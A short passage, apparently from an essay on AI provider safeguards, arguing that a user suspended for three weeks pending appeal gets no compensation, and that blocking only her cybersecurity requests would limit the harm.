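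She has still lost three weeks of access. If she lost a $3,000 job as a result, she gets no compensation under any of these safeguards, and a liability cap could leave her with little even if she sued. The provider could reduce the damage by blocking only her cybersecurity requests during the appeal, so she could keep using the model for her other clients.
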